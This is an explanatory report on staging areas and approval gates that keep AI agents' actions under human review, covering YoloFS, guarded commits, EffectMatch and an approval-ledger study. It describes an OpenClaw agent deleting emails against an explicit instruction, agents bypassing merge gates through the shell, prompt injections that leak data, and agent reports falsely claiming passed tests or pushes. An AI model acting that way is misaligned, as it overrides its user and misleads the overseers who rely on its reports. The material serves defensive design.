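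When the agent finishes, a separate program replays the journal and shows the user which files are new, changed, deleted or renamed. The user can commit the changes, abort the session, or leave everything staged for later. Aborting clears the staged changes and leaves the real disk untouched. Committing makes the real disk match the map, and the order of operations matters. If the agent has swapped the names of two files, for example, the program must first move one to a temporary name to avoid overwriting the other.

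The agent cannot commit or abort changes. YoloFS runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the agent's commands run inside the staged view. The kernel identifies requests from programs in that view and rejects any that would commit changes, alter access rules or answer a permission request.

### The older file systems behind the idea

Zhong and colleagues compare their design, YoloFS, with several earlier file systems that also kept changes separate from the original. The closest is the union file system, which puts a writable layer over a read-only one and shows the two as a single folder tree. Researchers have already used one such system, OverlayFS, to stage agents' changes.

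OverlayFS has two drawbacks as a staging area. Renaming a file copies its full contents into the writable layer, even if the contents haven't changed. A layer also records only the combined result of the agent's commands, so undoing a single command requires a new layer for each step, and every added layer slows file lookups. YoloFS avoids both problems by keeping file contents separate from names, and past states separate from the current one.

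File systems such as ZFS and Btrfs preserve older versions of files, but their snapshots don't correspond to an agent's session. If the user has been working in another window, restoring the whole disk could discard their work along with the agent's. Git tracks only selected files inside a project, and an agent can delete the Git history.

### What the tests of YoloFS found

Claude Code corrected eight of the 11 destructive tasks without extra instruction to look for damage. In one task, it saw that a formatting tool had rewritten two source files and deleted two documents. It investigated, went back to the earlier snapshot, and only then read the script and recognised it as destructive.

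Hiding the harmful code more deeply seemed to make little difference. Claude Code caught two of the three cases where a readable script did the damage, and two of the three where a compiled program did. This makes sense if it was judging the commands by their effects, but so few tasks provide only weak evidence.

Claude Code accepted the damage from the deployment script, from a setup script that replaced the project's configuration with production defaults, and from a supposed configuration fix that reset two settings files. YoloFS had not yet applied these changes to the real files, so a user could still have rejected them. No user made that decision in the experiment, so it doesn't show how many people would have noticed the damage. A hurried person might well agree with Claude Code, which judged the replaced configuration "safe and expected".

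On the same tasks, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running without YoloFS, stopped to ask permission for the commands, but its prompt didn't show the files the command would destroy. Zhong and colleagues counted these cases as neither success nor failure because a user could easily have approved the command.

The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks to test whether staging hindered the work. Each was a single operation, such as reading, copying or deleting a file, and some involved files outside the project. Claude Code completed 99% of the tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, a person had to answer an average of 0.4 requests per task, down from 0.9 without it. Codex also averaged 0.4, using a sandbox that prompted the user only when a command had to run outside it. Operations on files inside the project triggered no requests under YoloFS.

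These counts include only answers the agent needed to continue, so they leave out the review at the end. YoloFS moves some of the person's work to that review, so the counts don't measure how much effort it saves overall. YoloFS had little effect on speed in a test with a one-gigabyte staged file, reading and writing within about 2% of the ordinary disk's speed.

### Staging changes on a shared service

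Changes to files on one computer are easier to stage than changes to a shared service, because a single component can intercept every change and nobody else is affected until the commit. On a shared service such as GitLab, a platform similar to GitHub, many people work on the same issues and code. One write can also set off emails, automated tests and messages to other systems.

GitLab's *UX Proposal* outlines how staging could work on GitLab. It was still only a proposal in May 2026, and it describes staging as a long-term concept rather than a near-term roadmap item. According to the proposal, an agent's comment currently appears on GitLab immediately, notifications go out, and there is no built-in undo. Under the proposed design, the agent would read real data and run to the end of its task while GitLab held all of the agent's writes.

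In the proposal's example, the user would then receive a message that the agent had finished and that three changes were ready for review. These are a comment on one issue, a new issue with a title and two labels, and an edit to a code file that adds 14 lines and removes three. The user could approve all of them, some or none. GitLab would send notifications only when it applied the approved changes.

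According to the proposal, an AI produced the list of engineering changes this would require, so the list is a starting point rather than a design. It does show why a shared service is harder. GitLab would have to intercept every kind of write an agent can make and delay the resulting notifications, audit entries and test runs. It would also need to display changes to labels and issue fields as clearly as changes to code.

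When applying the changes, the service would also have to detect conflicts, because someone may have edited an issue since the agent read it. It would have to know which changes depend on others, because a comment that linked to the new issue would no longer make sense if the user approved the comment but rejected the issue. If one write failed after others had succeeded, the service would have to undo the earlier ones, and it could not fully do so if it had already sent their notifications.

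GitLab's proposal doesn't specify what an agent would see if it staged a comment and then read the issue again. The proposal describes all reads as real, which suggests that the comment would be missing. The agent might then conclude that its first attempt had failed and stage the comment again. YoloFS, by contrast, would show the agent its own change.

### What a staging area cannot hold

Staging cannot protect a secret that the agent has already read, so YoloFS pauses before sensitive reads. The user sets rules that allow access to particular paths, deny it, permit only reading, require approval for writes, or require approval every time. When approval is required, YoloFS stops the program and shows the user the file's path, the operation and the program's name. If nobody answers in time, it refuses access.

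Zhong and colleagues describe how this would work against a malicious software package that tries to read the user's login key while the agent is building a project. A permission prompt for the build command would look routine, but YoloFS would prompt the user about access to the key itself. The user can make the refusal permanent to avoid repeated prompts. This protection works only if the user recognises which files are sensitive and a rule covers them. If an agent has permission to read a project folder and someone has left a password in it, YoloFS will not prompt the user before the agent reads the password.

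Network requests also take effect immediately. YoloFS controls files and leaves other interfaces to other tools, so if a command uploads a document or starts a deployment, aborting the session restores only the local disk. An agent behind GitHub's firewall can still send data to a permitted site.

The staging area can also leak secrets. GitHub warns that an agent compromised by prompt injection could encode a secret in an ordinary comment. Filters that search for familiar patterns could miss it, and so could a person. By default, GitHub opens an issue when a run fails, but it leaves out the raw logs because they may contain secrets.

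Proposing a change can itself have side effects. A pull request holds code for review before it is merged, but opening one publishes its text and may notify people. If the patch or description contains a secret, rejecting the pull request will not undo the disclosure. A project that handles private material would need to keep proposals where only approvers can see them until they decide.

Opening a pull request can also start automated tests, which run the proposed code, perhaps on a machine with access to secrets. Pull requests created by GitHub Agentic Workflows do not start the project's tests by default. This is safer, but the maintainer may have to decide without fresh test results. Workflow authors can turn the tests on, and a cautious author would first check what the machine running them can access. If an issue started the workflow, GitHub by default adds a line to the pull request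 that closes the issue on merge, so approving the code also approves closing the issue.

An agent may need the real result of a write before it can take the next step. GitHub handles simple cases with placeholders. An agent that proposes a new issue receives a temporary name for it, which it can use in a comment. The executor later replaces that name with the real issue number. One operation can also depend on another, so that a comment announcing a fix is posted only after the fix has gone through.

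However, a placeholder cannot provide information that does not exist yet. If the agent has to deploy a website and check that it works, it cannot learn from a staged record whether the site will load. The system can pause at the deployment and wait for approval, or end the run there and start another after the executor deploys the site. Either way, the person approves the first part of the job without seeing the rest.

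The target may also change while a proposal waits. If someone has edited the code since the agent started, GitHub tries to merge the patch with the newer version. If the two conflict, GitHub applies the patch to the older version the agent worked from and leaves a person to resolve the conflict in the pull request. This catches edits to the same lines, but a patch can merge cleanly and still be wrong, for example if someone has meanwhile changed another file to rely on the old behaviour.

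Conflict checks can't catch an outdated comment, because adding a comment never conflicts with anything. Suppose the contributor fixes the leap-year bug while the reviewing agent's comment is waiting for approval. The executor could still post the comment without an error, and the contributor would read a complaint about a bug they had already fixed.

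## How an approval gate ties the decision to the action

A log entry reading "Alice approved" doesn't identify what Alice approved, and no program has to check it before acting. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Guarded Commits* that most systems keep approvals in this form, as a click in an interface or a line in an audit log. A program can then merge a change Alice never saw, and the log won't show that anything went wrong. With an approval gate, the executor performs an action only if it finds a valid approval for that specific action.

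### An instruction to ask first

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their own accounts, go through her email. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." It trashed and archived hundreds of messages anyway. When telling it to stop from her phone didn't work, she ran to the computer to kill its processes.

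Yue said the same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier text with a shorter version because the model can only work from a limited amount of text at once. The instruction disappeared in the process. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* described this as almost inevitable, since she had given the instruction only in the chat.

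The story comes from Yue's own posts, so AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) presents it as her account. The agent gave a different explanation. When Yue asked whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. This reply is weak evidence because her question had just repeated the instruction.

Either way, the agent had working access to the mailbox. Willison (2026), a software developer, posted a screenshot on his blog of the agent running mail commands directly. One was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. No other program checked whether Yue had agreed. Afterwards the agent wrote her rule into a memory file that survives compaction, which makes the rule harder to lose. But the agent could still trash messages without her approval, and a prompt injection in an email might cause it to.

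Limits enforced outside the model are more reliable than limits that depend on the model's behavior. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* (September 2026) describes an email feature for Anthropic's Claude that by default asks the user before sending. Claude can trash or archive a message but cannot permanently delete it. If the harness enforces the request to approve each email, that request is a gate until the user turns the setting off.

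### Why the executor holds the credential

Before agents, the person who approved a merge on GitHub usually also held the session token that authorised it. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that this tied the approval to the action without anyone having to design the link. An agent breaks that link if its own process holds the merge token while the maintainer reviews the change elsewhere, because the agent can then merge without her approval.

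Their remedy is credential confinement, which means that only the executor holds the credential for the irreversible action. They describe three ways to arrange it:

- A trusted component issues a short-lived token to the executor, valid for one transaction, one action and one starting version of the content.
- The network stops the agent from reaching the service that merges or publishes, and a proxy forwards a call only after checking the approval.
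- The operating system hides the credential from the agent's tools and leaves them a single call, which requests the action.

A team can combine these, but none of them works if the agent can take the same action another way. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, Claude Code and Cursor restrict access to files and the network but typically run terminal commands with access to the user's credentials. On such a machine, the agent can bypass a gate on the merge tool by pushing code from the terminal. The harnesses that restricted their file tools but left the shell open had a similar flaw.

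If the credential is confined, an attacker who takes over the agent cannot forge an approval or get past the executor, but can still prevent approved actions from happening.

### What the guarded-commit design records

The guarded-commit design treats each irreversible action as a transaction, but only in the sense that certain inputs stay fixed until the executor acts. A trusted component, the transaction manager, fixes two of these inputs at the start. One is the version of the governance policy, which defines what actions need approval, from whom and on what evidence. The other is the current end of the ledger, a list of decisions and evidence. The system adds records to the ledger but never changes old ones.

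The transaction also has a plan, which is a graph of steps such as fetching material, running checks, asking a person and acting. Suppose the project lets any maintainer approve ordinary code but requires its security lead to approve changes to deployment settings. The plan then has two branches, each with its own approval step before the merge. A validator checks in advance that no branch reaches the merge without the right kind of approval.

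The executor also needs a record of which branch the run took, so a trusted part of the system records the steps as they happen. This record is called the path witness. The language model never supplies it, because a hijacked agent could falsely claim to have taken the branch with the easier approval.

When the approver decides, the system adds a record to the ledger. The record contains her decision, her identity, the policy version, the time, the evidence she saw and a hash of the content. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file or message. Changing one character produces a different hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same hash.

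Bindschaedler and colleagues designed this for workflows with a known graph of steps, but an agent working in a loop doesn't have one. A propose-not-execute design largely avoids this problem because the plan only needs to cover what happens after the agent submits its proposals.

### The four conditions

The executor acts only if four conditions hold. The paper states them mostly in words, and the formulas here condense them. Let *a* be the action, *x* the content the executor is about to apply, *w* the path witness and *r* the approval record. Let *p* and *n* be the policy version and ledger position fixed at the start, and let *H* be the hash function.

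1. The run took a path that the validator had checked, and the approval on that path was of the kind the path requires. The plan attaches an obligation to each path, consisting of a test φ for whether the obligation applies, a required type of approval *t*, and a set *B* of approval steps that would satisfy it.

```
w is a path to a in the validated plan
φ(w) is true for exactly one obligation (φ, t, B)
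r resolves a step b in both w and B, with type(b) = t
```

If the pull request changes deployment settings, an ordinary maintainer's approval fails this condition even though it is genuine.

2. Whoever or whatever made the decision made it under the policy version and ledger position fixed at the start.

```
(policy(r), position(r)) = (p, n)
```

3. The executor is about to apply exactly the content in the approval record.

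```
H(x) = hash(r)
```

If the approver edits a proposal *y* by making a change Δ, the record holds three hashes, and the executor must apply the edited version:

```
H_pre = H(y)      H_Δ = H(Δ)      H_post = H(Δ applied to y)
H(x) = H_post
```

4. The decision came from an acceptable source. A new human decision needs no further check. The system may reuse an old decision only if the old and new contexts *c′* and *c* match after a standard clean-up *K*, and the earlier approver's authority passes a freshness test. The old decision must itself be an original one, and the reuse gets its own record. An automated rule may decide only if the checks declared for it pass.

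```
source(r) = human, or
source(r) = reuse, with K(c) = K(c′), authority fresh, root original, or
source(r) = rule, with every declared check passed
```

Reuse and rules still need care, since in replays of past decisions both sometimes disagreed with what people had decided.

The reviewing agent's comment illustrates the three hashes in the third condition. The agent proposes "This accepts 29 February 1900, which never existed." The maintainer adds "Could you include a test?" and approves. `H_pre` identifies the agent's sentence, `H_Δ` her addition and `H_post` the two together. The executor can post only the combined text. Anyone who later investigates a bad comment can also tell whether the agent or the maintainer wrote the bad part.

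None of the four conditions requires the decision to be an approval, and a rejection is also a decision about specific content under a specific policy. Bindschaedler and colleagues presumably took this requirement for granted, but a programmer who implements the list literally would need to add it.

The second condition, fixing the policy, prevents a run from combining an approval given under one set of rules with checks from another. But if the project tightens its rules while a transaction is open, the executor still applies the old ones. A team that changes its policy because of an attack would also have to cancel its open transactions.

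### When the content changes after approval

Suppose the contributor fixes the leap-year bug and the reviewing agent proposes merging the pull request. The maintainer reads the corrected file and approves it, and the record stores the file's hash, H1. Before the merge, the contributor pushes another change to the file. The executor hashes the file it is about to merge and gets H2. Since H2 differs from H1, the executor refuses to merge, and the maintainer has to review the file again.

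The refusal applies to any new change, whether it corrects a spelling mistake or inserts a way to steal passwords. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* describes the risks of careless code reaching the main branch without review and of an attacker waiting for approval before adding something dangerous.

The comparison protects the merge only if the hash covers everything the merge would apply and the executor applies the same copy it checked. A hash of only the date function's file would miss a new file elsewhere in the pull request. If the executor checks one copy and then asks GitHub to merge the latest version, the contributor could push a change between the check and the merge.

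Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without the second safeguard in *Beyond Approved Actions*. They built EffectMatch, a program that ties each approval to one execution and to the exact result the program has checked. In one test, EffectMatch checked an invoice marked "paid", then the researchers substituted a version marked "cancelled". EffectMatch refused the substitute in all 20 runs. When the researchers removed the tie between check and result, it committed the cancelled version in all 20 runs, even though the approval's signature, expiry date and one-use limit were still in force.

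### When the branch moves and the patch does not

Comparing hashes is less help when the approved patch stays the same but the code it depends on changes. Suppose the contributor's date function calls a helper, `is_leap`, which takes a year. While the pull request waits, another maintainer merges a change to the main branch that makes `is_leap` take a full date. The two changes touch different files, so they merge without a conflict. The patch still has the hash H1, but the date function no longer works.

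Whether the gate catches this depends on what the project includes in the approval:

| What the approval covers | Result when `is_leap` changes | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The patch | The executor merges the broken code | Misses every change outside the patch |
| The patch and the version of the branch beneath it | The executor refuses | Also refuses after unrelated changes |
| The patch, with new tests on the combined code | The executor refuses if a test fails | Catches only what the tests cover |

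*Guarded Commits* does not settle the choice, because it does not specify what counts as the content of a merge. To determine whether an earlier decision on a pull request can be reused, it compares the repository, the policy version, the patch and the output of tests and code analysis, but not the version of the branch. An old approval could therefore carry over to a changed branch if the test results looked the same. The paper acknowledges that reuse is safe only when the comparison includes everything relevant to the decision or a check covers whatever it omits.

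Requiring an unchanged branch is the safest rule, but it can be impractical. Suppose other changes reach the main branch at random, three times an hour on average. The chance that the branch has not moved between the start of a review and the merge is about 61% if ten minutes pass, but only about 5% if an hour passes. At that rate, the maintainer would spend much of her time approving the same patch again. For a busy project, running the tests on the combined code is usually the better compromise. A second approval makes more sense for changes to something like login code, where a bug that the tests miss could do serious harm.

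GitHub offers a mix of these rules. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a project can require a new approval when the patch changes, or when the merge base introduces new changes. The merge base is the last version that the pull request and the main branch share. It doesn't move just because someone else merges a change, so this setting alone would probably leave the approval in place in the `is_leap` example.

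A project can also require contributors to bring their branches up to date before merging, so that the tests run against the current code. Or it can use a merge queue, which tests each pull request together with the latest main branch and the pull requests ahead of it. Either method would catch the broken helper if a test calls the date function.

### When the circumstances change

An approval can remain in place after the facts behind it change, as when a branch moves. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a company approves paying an invoice, then puts the vendor on a blocklist before the payment goes out. The request hasn't changed, so a check of its content alone would let it through. EffectMatch therefore also ties the approval to the state of the task and the version of the plan, and refuses the request if either has changed. Somebody still has to decide in advance to include the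 vendor's status in that state.

An expiry time covers some of what nobody thought to list. Knowing how quickly approvals become invalid would help in choosing a sensible one, and the nearest measurements come from automated control systems. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, simulated five systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler, in which a program must approve each adjustment. Of the approvals that were correct when given, between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer valid eight simulation steps later, depending on the system.

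Instead of a fixed deadline, they estimated how long each approval would last:

```
steps an approval lasts ≈ distance from the limit ÷ recent change per step
```

The sensor network, for instance, is allowed to lose at most 10% of its data packets. If it is losing 6% and the rate has recently changed by one percentage point per step, the approval lasts about four steps, and then the system falls back on a safe default. With this rule, the share of approvals that were no longer valid when used fell to between 0% and 1.8%. Part of the improvement may come from letting fewer actions through, and a sudden jump can still invalidate an approval before it expires.

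No such formula exists for a maintainer's approval of a code change, and eight simulation steps don't correspond to any number of hours. The study does suggest that a short deadline isn't always enough. In two of the systems, nearly half of all verdicts had flipped, in one direction or the other, after a single step, and waiting longer made little difference. Checking the relevant facts just before acting, if the executor can, is better than guessing how long they will stay true.

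An approved action can also have effects that its description leaves out. For example, a database may be set up to send a notification whenever an invoice changes, so approving the change triggers a message that nobody approved. EffectMatch carries out the change provisionally, lists everything the database altered, and compares that list with the approved effects. Researchers planted an extra, missing or altered result in 27 runs. EffectMatch rejected all 27, while a rule that examined only the command allowed them all.

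This works for a database that can hold a change open before committing it. On GitHub, EffectMatch could only reread an issue after changing it. It detected every planted mismatch and stopped the work that depended on the mismatched change, but the change stayed in place.

### When the executor has to try again

Suppose the executor sends the approved comment to GitHub and the connection fails before a reply arrives. The comment may or may not have been posted, so the contributor may never get it if the executor does nothing, or may get it twice if the executor sends it again.

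An idempotency key solves this where the outside service supports it. The executor attaches a label to the request, and the service records the labels it has handled so that it doesn't repeat an action if the same label arrives again. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the key from the hash of the approval record, so every retry under one approval carries the same key. If the key were made from the comment's text instead, and the maintainer later approved an identical comment on purpose, the service would treat it as a repeat and not post it.

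If the service ignores such keys, the executor cannot be certain of acting exactly once. As a precaution, Zhang and colleagues' EffectMatch marks an approval as used before it sends anything. The approval stays used even if the program crashes a moment later, so another attempt needs new approval. When they disabled the one-use rule, a repeated request produced a duplicate effect in all 20 runs.

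In another test, the researchers stopped the program after it had saved its result but before it had recorded that it was finished. All 90 results were correct, but EffectMatch still held up the work that depended on them because a new process had no record to rely on. This caution is reasonable for payments, but for comments on a pull request, many project teams would rather risk an occasional duplicate.

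### Who may approve, and what silence means

An approval should count only if the approver has authority over that kind of action. In the guarded-commit design, the policy specifies the authority required at each approval step. GitHub accepts approving reviews from people with write access, and a project can also require approval from the designated owner of the affected code.

The agent must not approve its own proposal, even after a careful review. Whatever misled it while it wrote the patch, such as an outdated comment or a prompt injection, may still be in its context when it checks the patch. Zhang and colleagues apply the same rule to the list of effects being approved. If the agent derives that list from its own request, comparing the actual effects with the list only confirms that the agent did what it meant to do, which they call "self-attestation". In one of their tests, the effects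 matched the list, but the list came from an untrusted source. EffectMatch refused all 20 times, and accepted all 20 times when the researchers removed the check on the source.

To keep the two roles separate, the approval has to arrive by a route the agent cannot use, just as the credential has to stay where the agent cannot read it. Recording separate names in a log is not enough, because an agent that can use the maintainer's logged-in browser could press the approve button as her, and the log would show a valid human approval.

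GitHub can require that someone other than the person who made the latest push approves it. But if a developer asks an agent for a patch and the agent pushes it under its own account, a rule that compares accounts would treat the developer as an independent approver. She is independent of the agent, but she asked for the change and may want it merged. Whether a second person should review the change depends on the stakes. Bindschaedler and colleagues cover only one decision-maker per approval step and leave approval by several people to later work.

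If nobody answers a request for approval, the proposed action should not go ahead. A guarded commit stays blocked until someone makes a decision, and a pull request can't be merged into a protected branch until it has the required reviews. If silence counted as consent after a day, proposals could go through without review, and an attacker could exploit this by submitting one over a holiday weekend. The system can instead send the request to another authorised person. It should also withdraw proposals that have waited too long, since they may be out of date by the time anyone answers.

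### How GitHub's branch protection compares

Branch protection is GitHub's set of rules for important branches, and many projects already use it as their approval gate. It meets some of the guarded-commit conditions:

| Situation | Guarded commit | GitHub branch protection |
|---|---|---|
| The content changes after approval | The executor refuses | GitHub dismisses the approval if the project has turned that setting on |
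| The rules change after approval | The old rules apply until the transaction ends | GitHub does not tie the approval to a version of the rules |
| Someone asks later what the approver saw | The ledger holds a copy of the evidence | GitHub records the patch, but not a fixed copy of the other evidence |
| Someone tries to skip the gate | The executor refuses, if it alone holds the credential | Administrators can skip it by default |

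The last row matters most for agents. An agent that runs with an administrator's credentials is exempt from the project's rules unless the project applies them to administrators too. A maintainer could set up required reviews, see them work for every outside contributor, and not realise that her own agent can merge without a review.

GitHub took years to tie approvals firmly to what people had approved. *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes two gaps that GitHub closed that June. Users could prepare a merge on their own computers, add unreviewed changes, and push the result to a protected branch. GitHub also added up approvals from separate pull requests that pointed to the same version of the code and the same target branch, so a merge could go through even if no single pull request had enough approvals. After the fix, a merge prepared by hand had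 to match the one GitHub would make, and an approval counted only for its own pull request.

A project on GitHub can get much of the protection without building anything if it dismisses outdated approvals, applies the rules to administrators and keeps merge credentials away from its agents. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that their contract adds little where a team's tools already provide the same records and checks. GitHub mainly lacks the stored evidence, which matters more for investigating a bad merge than for preventing one.

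### How far anyone has tested the design

The main test of the guarded-commit design was of its validator, which checks plans for routes around an approval step. Bindschaedler and colleagues generated 999 artificial plans from 333 branching layouts. Some plans were sound, while others had an approval step removed, used the wrong kind, or covered only some of the branches. The validator accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one.

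This shows that the algorithm works on the three faults its authors had in mind, but real plans may have others. The artificial plans contained no loops, so a workflow that sends a change back for correction and tries again must first be written out as a finite series of steps. Even an algorithm with a perfect score would not detect a route missing from the plan, such as a script that someone added later and never declared.

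The researchers also rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past decisions on code, translations and writing suggestions. Wherever the data included the approved content, they reproduced its hash. This suggests that keeping such records is practical, but the test had no executor controlling a real action, and the data contained no proof of any approver's authority.

Nobody has compared a working guarded-commit system with an ordinary approval process, such as GitHub's branch protection combined with its checks on agents, so it is unknown how many bad actions the extra conditions would stop or how often they would delay good ones. The guarantee also assumes that none of the transaction manager, the validator, the executor and the service that writes to the ledger has been compromised, since an attacker who controls any one of them can defeat it. Even when all four work correctly, they establish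 only that an authorised person approved this exact content, and that person may have been wrong to approve it.

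## What the human approver needs to see

An approval gate can enforce only the decision it receives, so much depends on what the maintainer sees before deciding.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a command that nobody could judge from the request alone. A user asks a coding agent to remove a project's build files, which the computer can regenerate, and recompile the program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. What `clean` deletes depends on a file in the project called the Makefile. The same command, with the same hash, deletes only the `build/` folder in one project but the source code and Git history in another.

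An approver could see four kinds of evidence about this command. In the project that loses its source code, they might look like this:

| Evidence | What the approver sees | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The command | `make clean && make` | Leaves out what the Makefile does |
| A predicted effect | "Will probably delete generated files" | May be wrong about code that nobody has run |
| An observed effect | "A trial run on a copy deleted `src/` and `.git/`" | Covers one run in one environment |
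| The agent's own account | "Cleaned and rebuilt the project" | The agent may not know what it deleted |

Wu and colleagues compared predicted with observed effects, using a language model as the approver. Both kinds of evidence greatly reduced harm, but the approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions of the same tasks when it saw predictions, compared with 1.0% when it saw observations. A human approver might do better with a prediction, especially if she reads the Makefile, but she would also have to read every script the command calls.

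The effects observed in a trial run are not conclusive either. A tool may behave differently the next time it runs, and malicious code could detect the trial and avoid doing harm during it. A trial also has to run without network access, so the approver learns that the command tried to contact a site, but not what would have happened if it had connected.

### An acceptable step that completes something forbidden

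Even an accurate account of one action can leave out the reason to reject it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, but approving the request would send the auditor the raw rows, which the user prohibited.

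In a cumulative violation, a last step that is acceptable on its own completes something the user forbade, so the approver can recognize the violation only by seeing the earlier steps. A local violation is visible in the request itself, such as when the agent asks to email a prohibited recipient.

Putting the email in a staging area doesn't help if the approver sees only the file name and the address. In this case she could open the attachment and notice the raw rows, but that becomes harder when the file is long or when the agent has mixed the forbidden data with material it was allowed to send.

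Hossain and colleagues' remedy is an interface they call the Cumulative Consent Ledger. A recorder outside the agent logs each call the agent makes and what the call did, without using the agent's description of it. A monitor then keeps track of where the contents of each file came from. If the agent writes a new file *z′* after reading the inputs *z₁* to *zₖ*, the monitor applies this rule:

```
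origins(z′) ⊇ origins(z₁) ∪ ... ∪ origins(zₖ)
```

The new file inherits the origins of everything the agent read to make it, including inputs it didn't copy from. This rule is deliberately cautious, but it can't settle the invoice case alone, because a file containing only the correct totals also comes from the raw rows. The monitor therefore has to consider both what the agent used and how it made the file.

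Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the combined effect with the user's limits and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its records are incomplete, "unknown". The "unknown" verdict exists so that a gap in the log doesn't count as evidence of safety.

### What 80 people approved

Hossain and colleagues tested the interface on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, with 20 assigned to each of four designs. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which violated the user's limits, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests concerned email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some came at the end of a 12-step task.

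The first design was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a complete log in time order.

The ledger contained the same facts as the log, arranged differently. It quoted the user's limits at the top and showed the exact action beside the file's history. A statement just above the buttons connected them: the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The approver could open the events behind that statement. The ledger never labelled a request as a violation, so the volunteers still had to judge that themselves.

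| Interface | Unsafe requests approved, of 120 | Legitimate requests approved, of 120 | Correct answers about the request | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| With exact details | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| With limits and full log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

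Volunteers approved 37 fewer unsafe requests with the ledger than with the conventional prompt. Switching from the prompt to the full log accounted for 27 of the 37, so most of the improvement came from giving people more information.

The evidence that organising the information helps is weaker. After adjusting for differences between volunteers and between scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true difference under their statistical model, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger may well be better, but the study is too small to rule out that it makes no difference. Hossain and colleagues also call their analysis exploratory because they did not register it in advance.

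The loss of legitimate approvals looks small here partly because half of the requests were harmful. Suppose instead that five in 1,000 proposals are harmful, as in the earlier calculation of when a review is worthwhile. If the study's rates still applied, switching from the conventional prompt to the ledger would stop one or two more harmful proposals and block about 58 more legitimate ones. That is a good trade if a harmful proposal costs $10,000 and the agent can resubmit a blocked legitimate one in a minute, but a poor trade if the stakes are low. The rates would probably change, though, because people who seldom see a harmful request are likely to look less carefully.

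The ledger did not help volunteers catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved seven of 30 such requests with the ledger and seven of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too compressed for these cases, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

### How often the monitor finds the violation

The statements the volunteers read were correct. In real use, the monitor has to work them out, and if it misses a violation, the approver gets no statement about it. Hossain and colleagues therefore also tested the monitor without people, on 120 actions that broke the user's limits and 120 harmless ones.

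The monitor correctly flagged 107 of the 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven, and returned "unknown" for six. It raised false alarms on five of the harmless actions. It did better on local violations, where it caught 38 of 40, than on cumulative ones, where it caught 69 of 80. The researchers then removed parts of the monitor to see which ones it needed:

| Monitor | Cumulative violations found, of 80 | False alarms, of 120 |
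|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 | 5 |
| Without the links showing where files came from | 48 | 6 |
| Without the user's limits | 30 | 15 |
| Without the accumulated record of earlier steps | 16 | 3 |
| With some events missing from the log | 51 | 8 |

When the monitor didn't have the user's limits, it found fewer than half as many violations and raised three times as many false alarms. A general warning about sensitive data is therefore a poor substitute for knowing what the user prohibited.

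The monitor can also block actions directly. In 240 runs with malicious material, two small language models carried out an unauthorised action 110 times without the monitor and 13 times when it blocked every violation and unknown. With this blocking, they completed 206 of 240 legitimate tasks, down from 214. When the log was incomplete, they completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknowns to a person instead, with a statement of what is missing.

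Hossain and colleagues warn that a ledger that presents a wrong consequence as certain could do more damage than a plain log, but they did not test whether people notice when a stated consequence is wrong.

### The agent's own account

Agents usually finish a task by writing a report, which many users read instead of the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with logs from a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a report referred to about one in 11 of the agent's actions.

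That figure overstates the problem. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so "updated all the tests" would have counted as one action even if the agent had edited 20 files. The approver also doesn't need a list of every file the agent opened.

Unsupported claims are more worrying. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass" although it had searched the test files but never run them. In another report, the agent claimed to have pushed its changes to the remote repository, but the log contained no push.

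The study doesn't establish how common such claims are. The researchers had a language model check claims against the logs, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had marked 67% of those claims as supported, but the researchers found support for only 36%, so they drew no conclusions from the model's count. The 36% isn't an estimate for reports in general either, because they chose the 99 claims to cover the model's different verdicts.

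They also found that when an agent departed from its stated plan, the steps in its report tended to resemble the plan more than what it actually did. The comparison sorted steps into six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it doesn't show that the reported results were false. But a report that matches the plan is weak evidence that the agent followed it.

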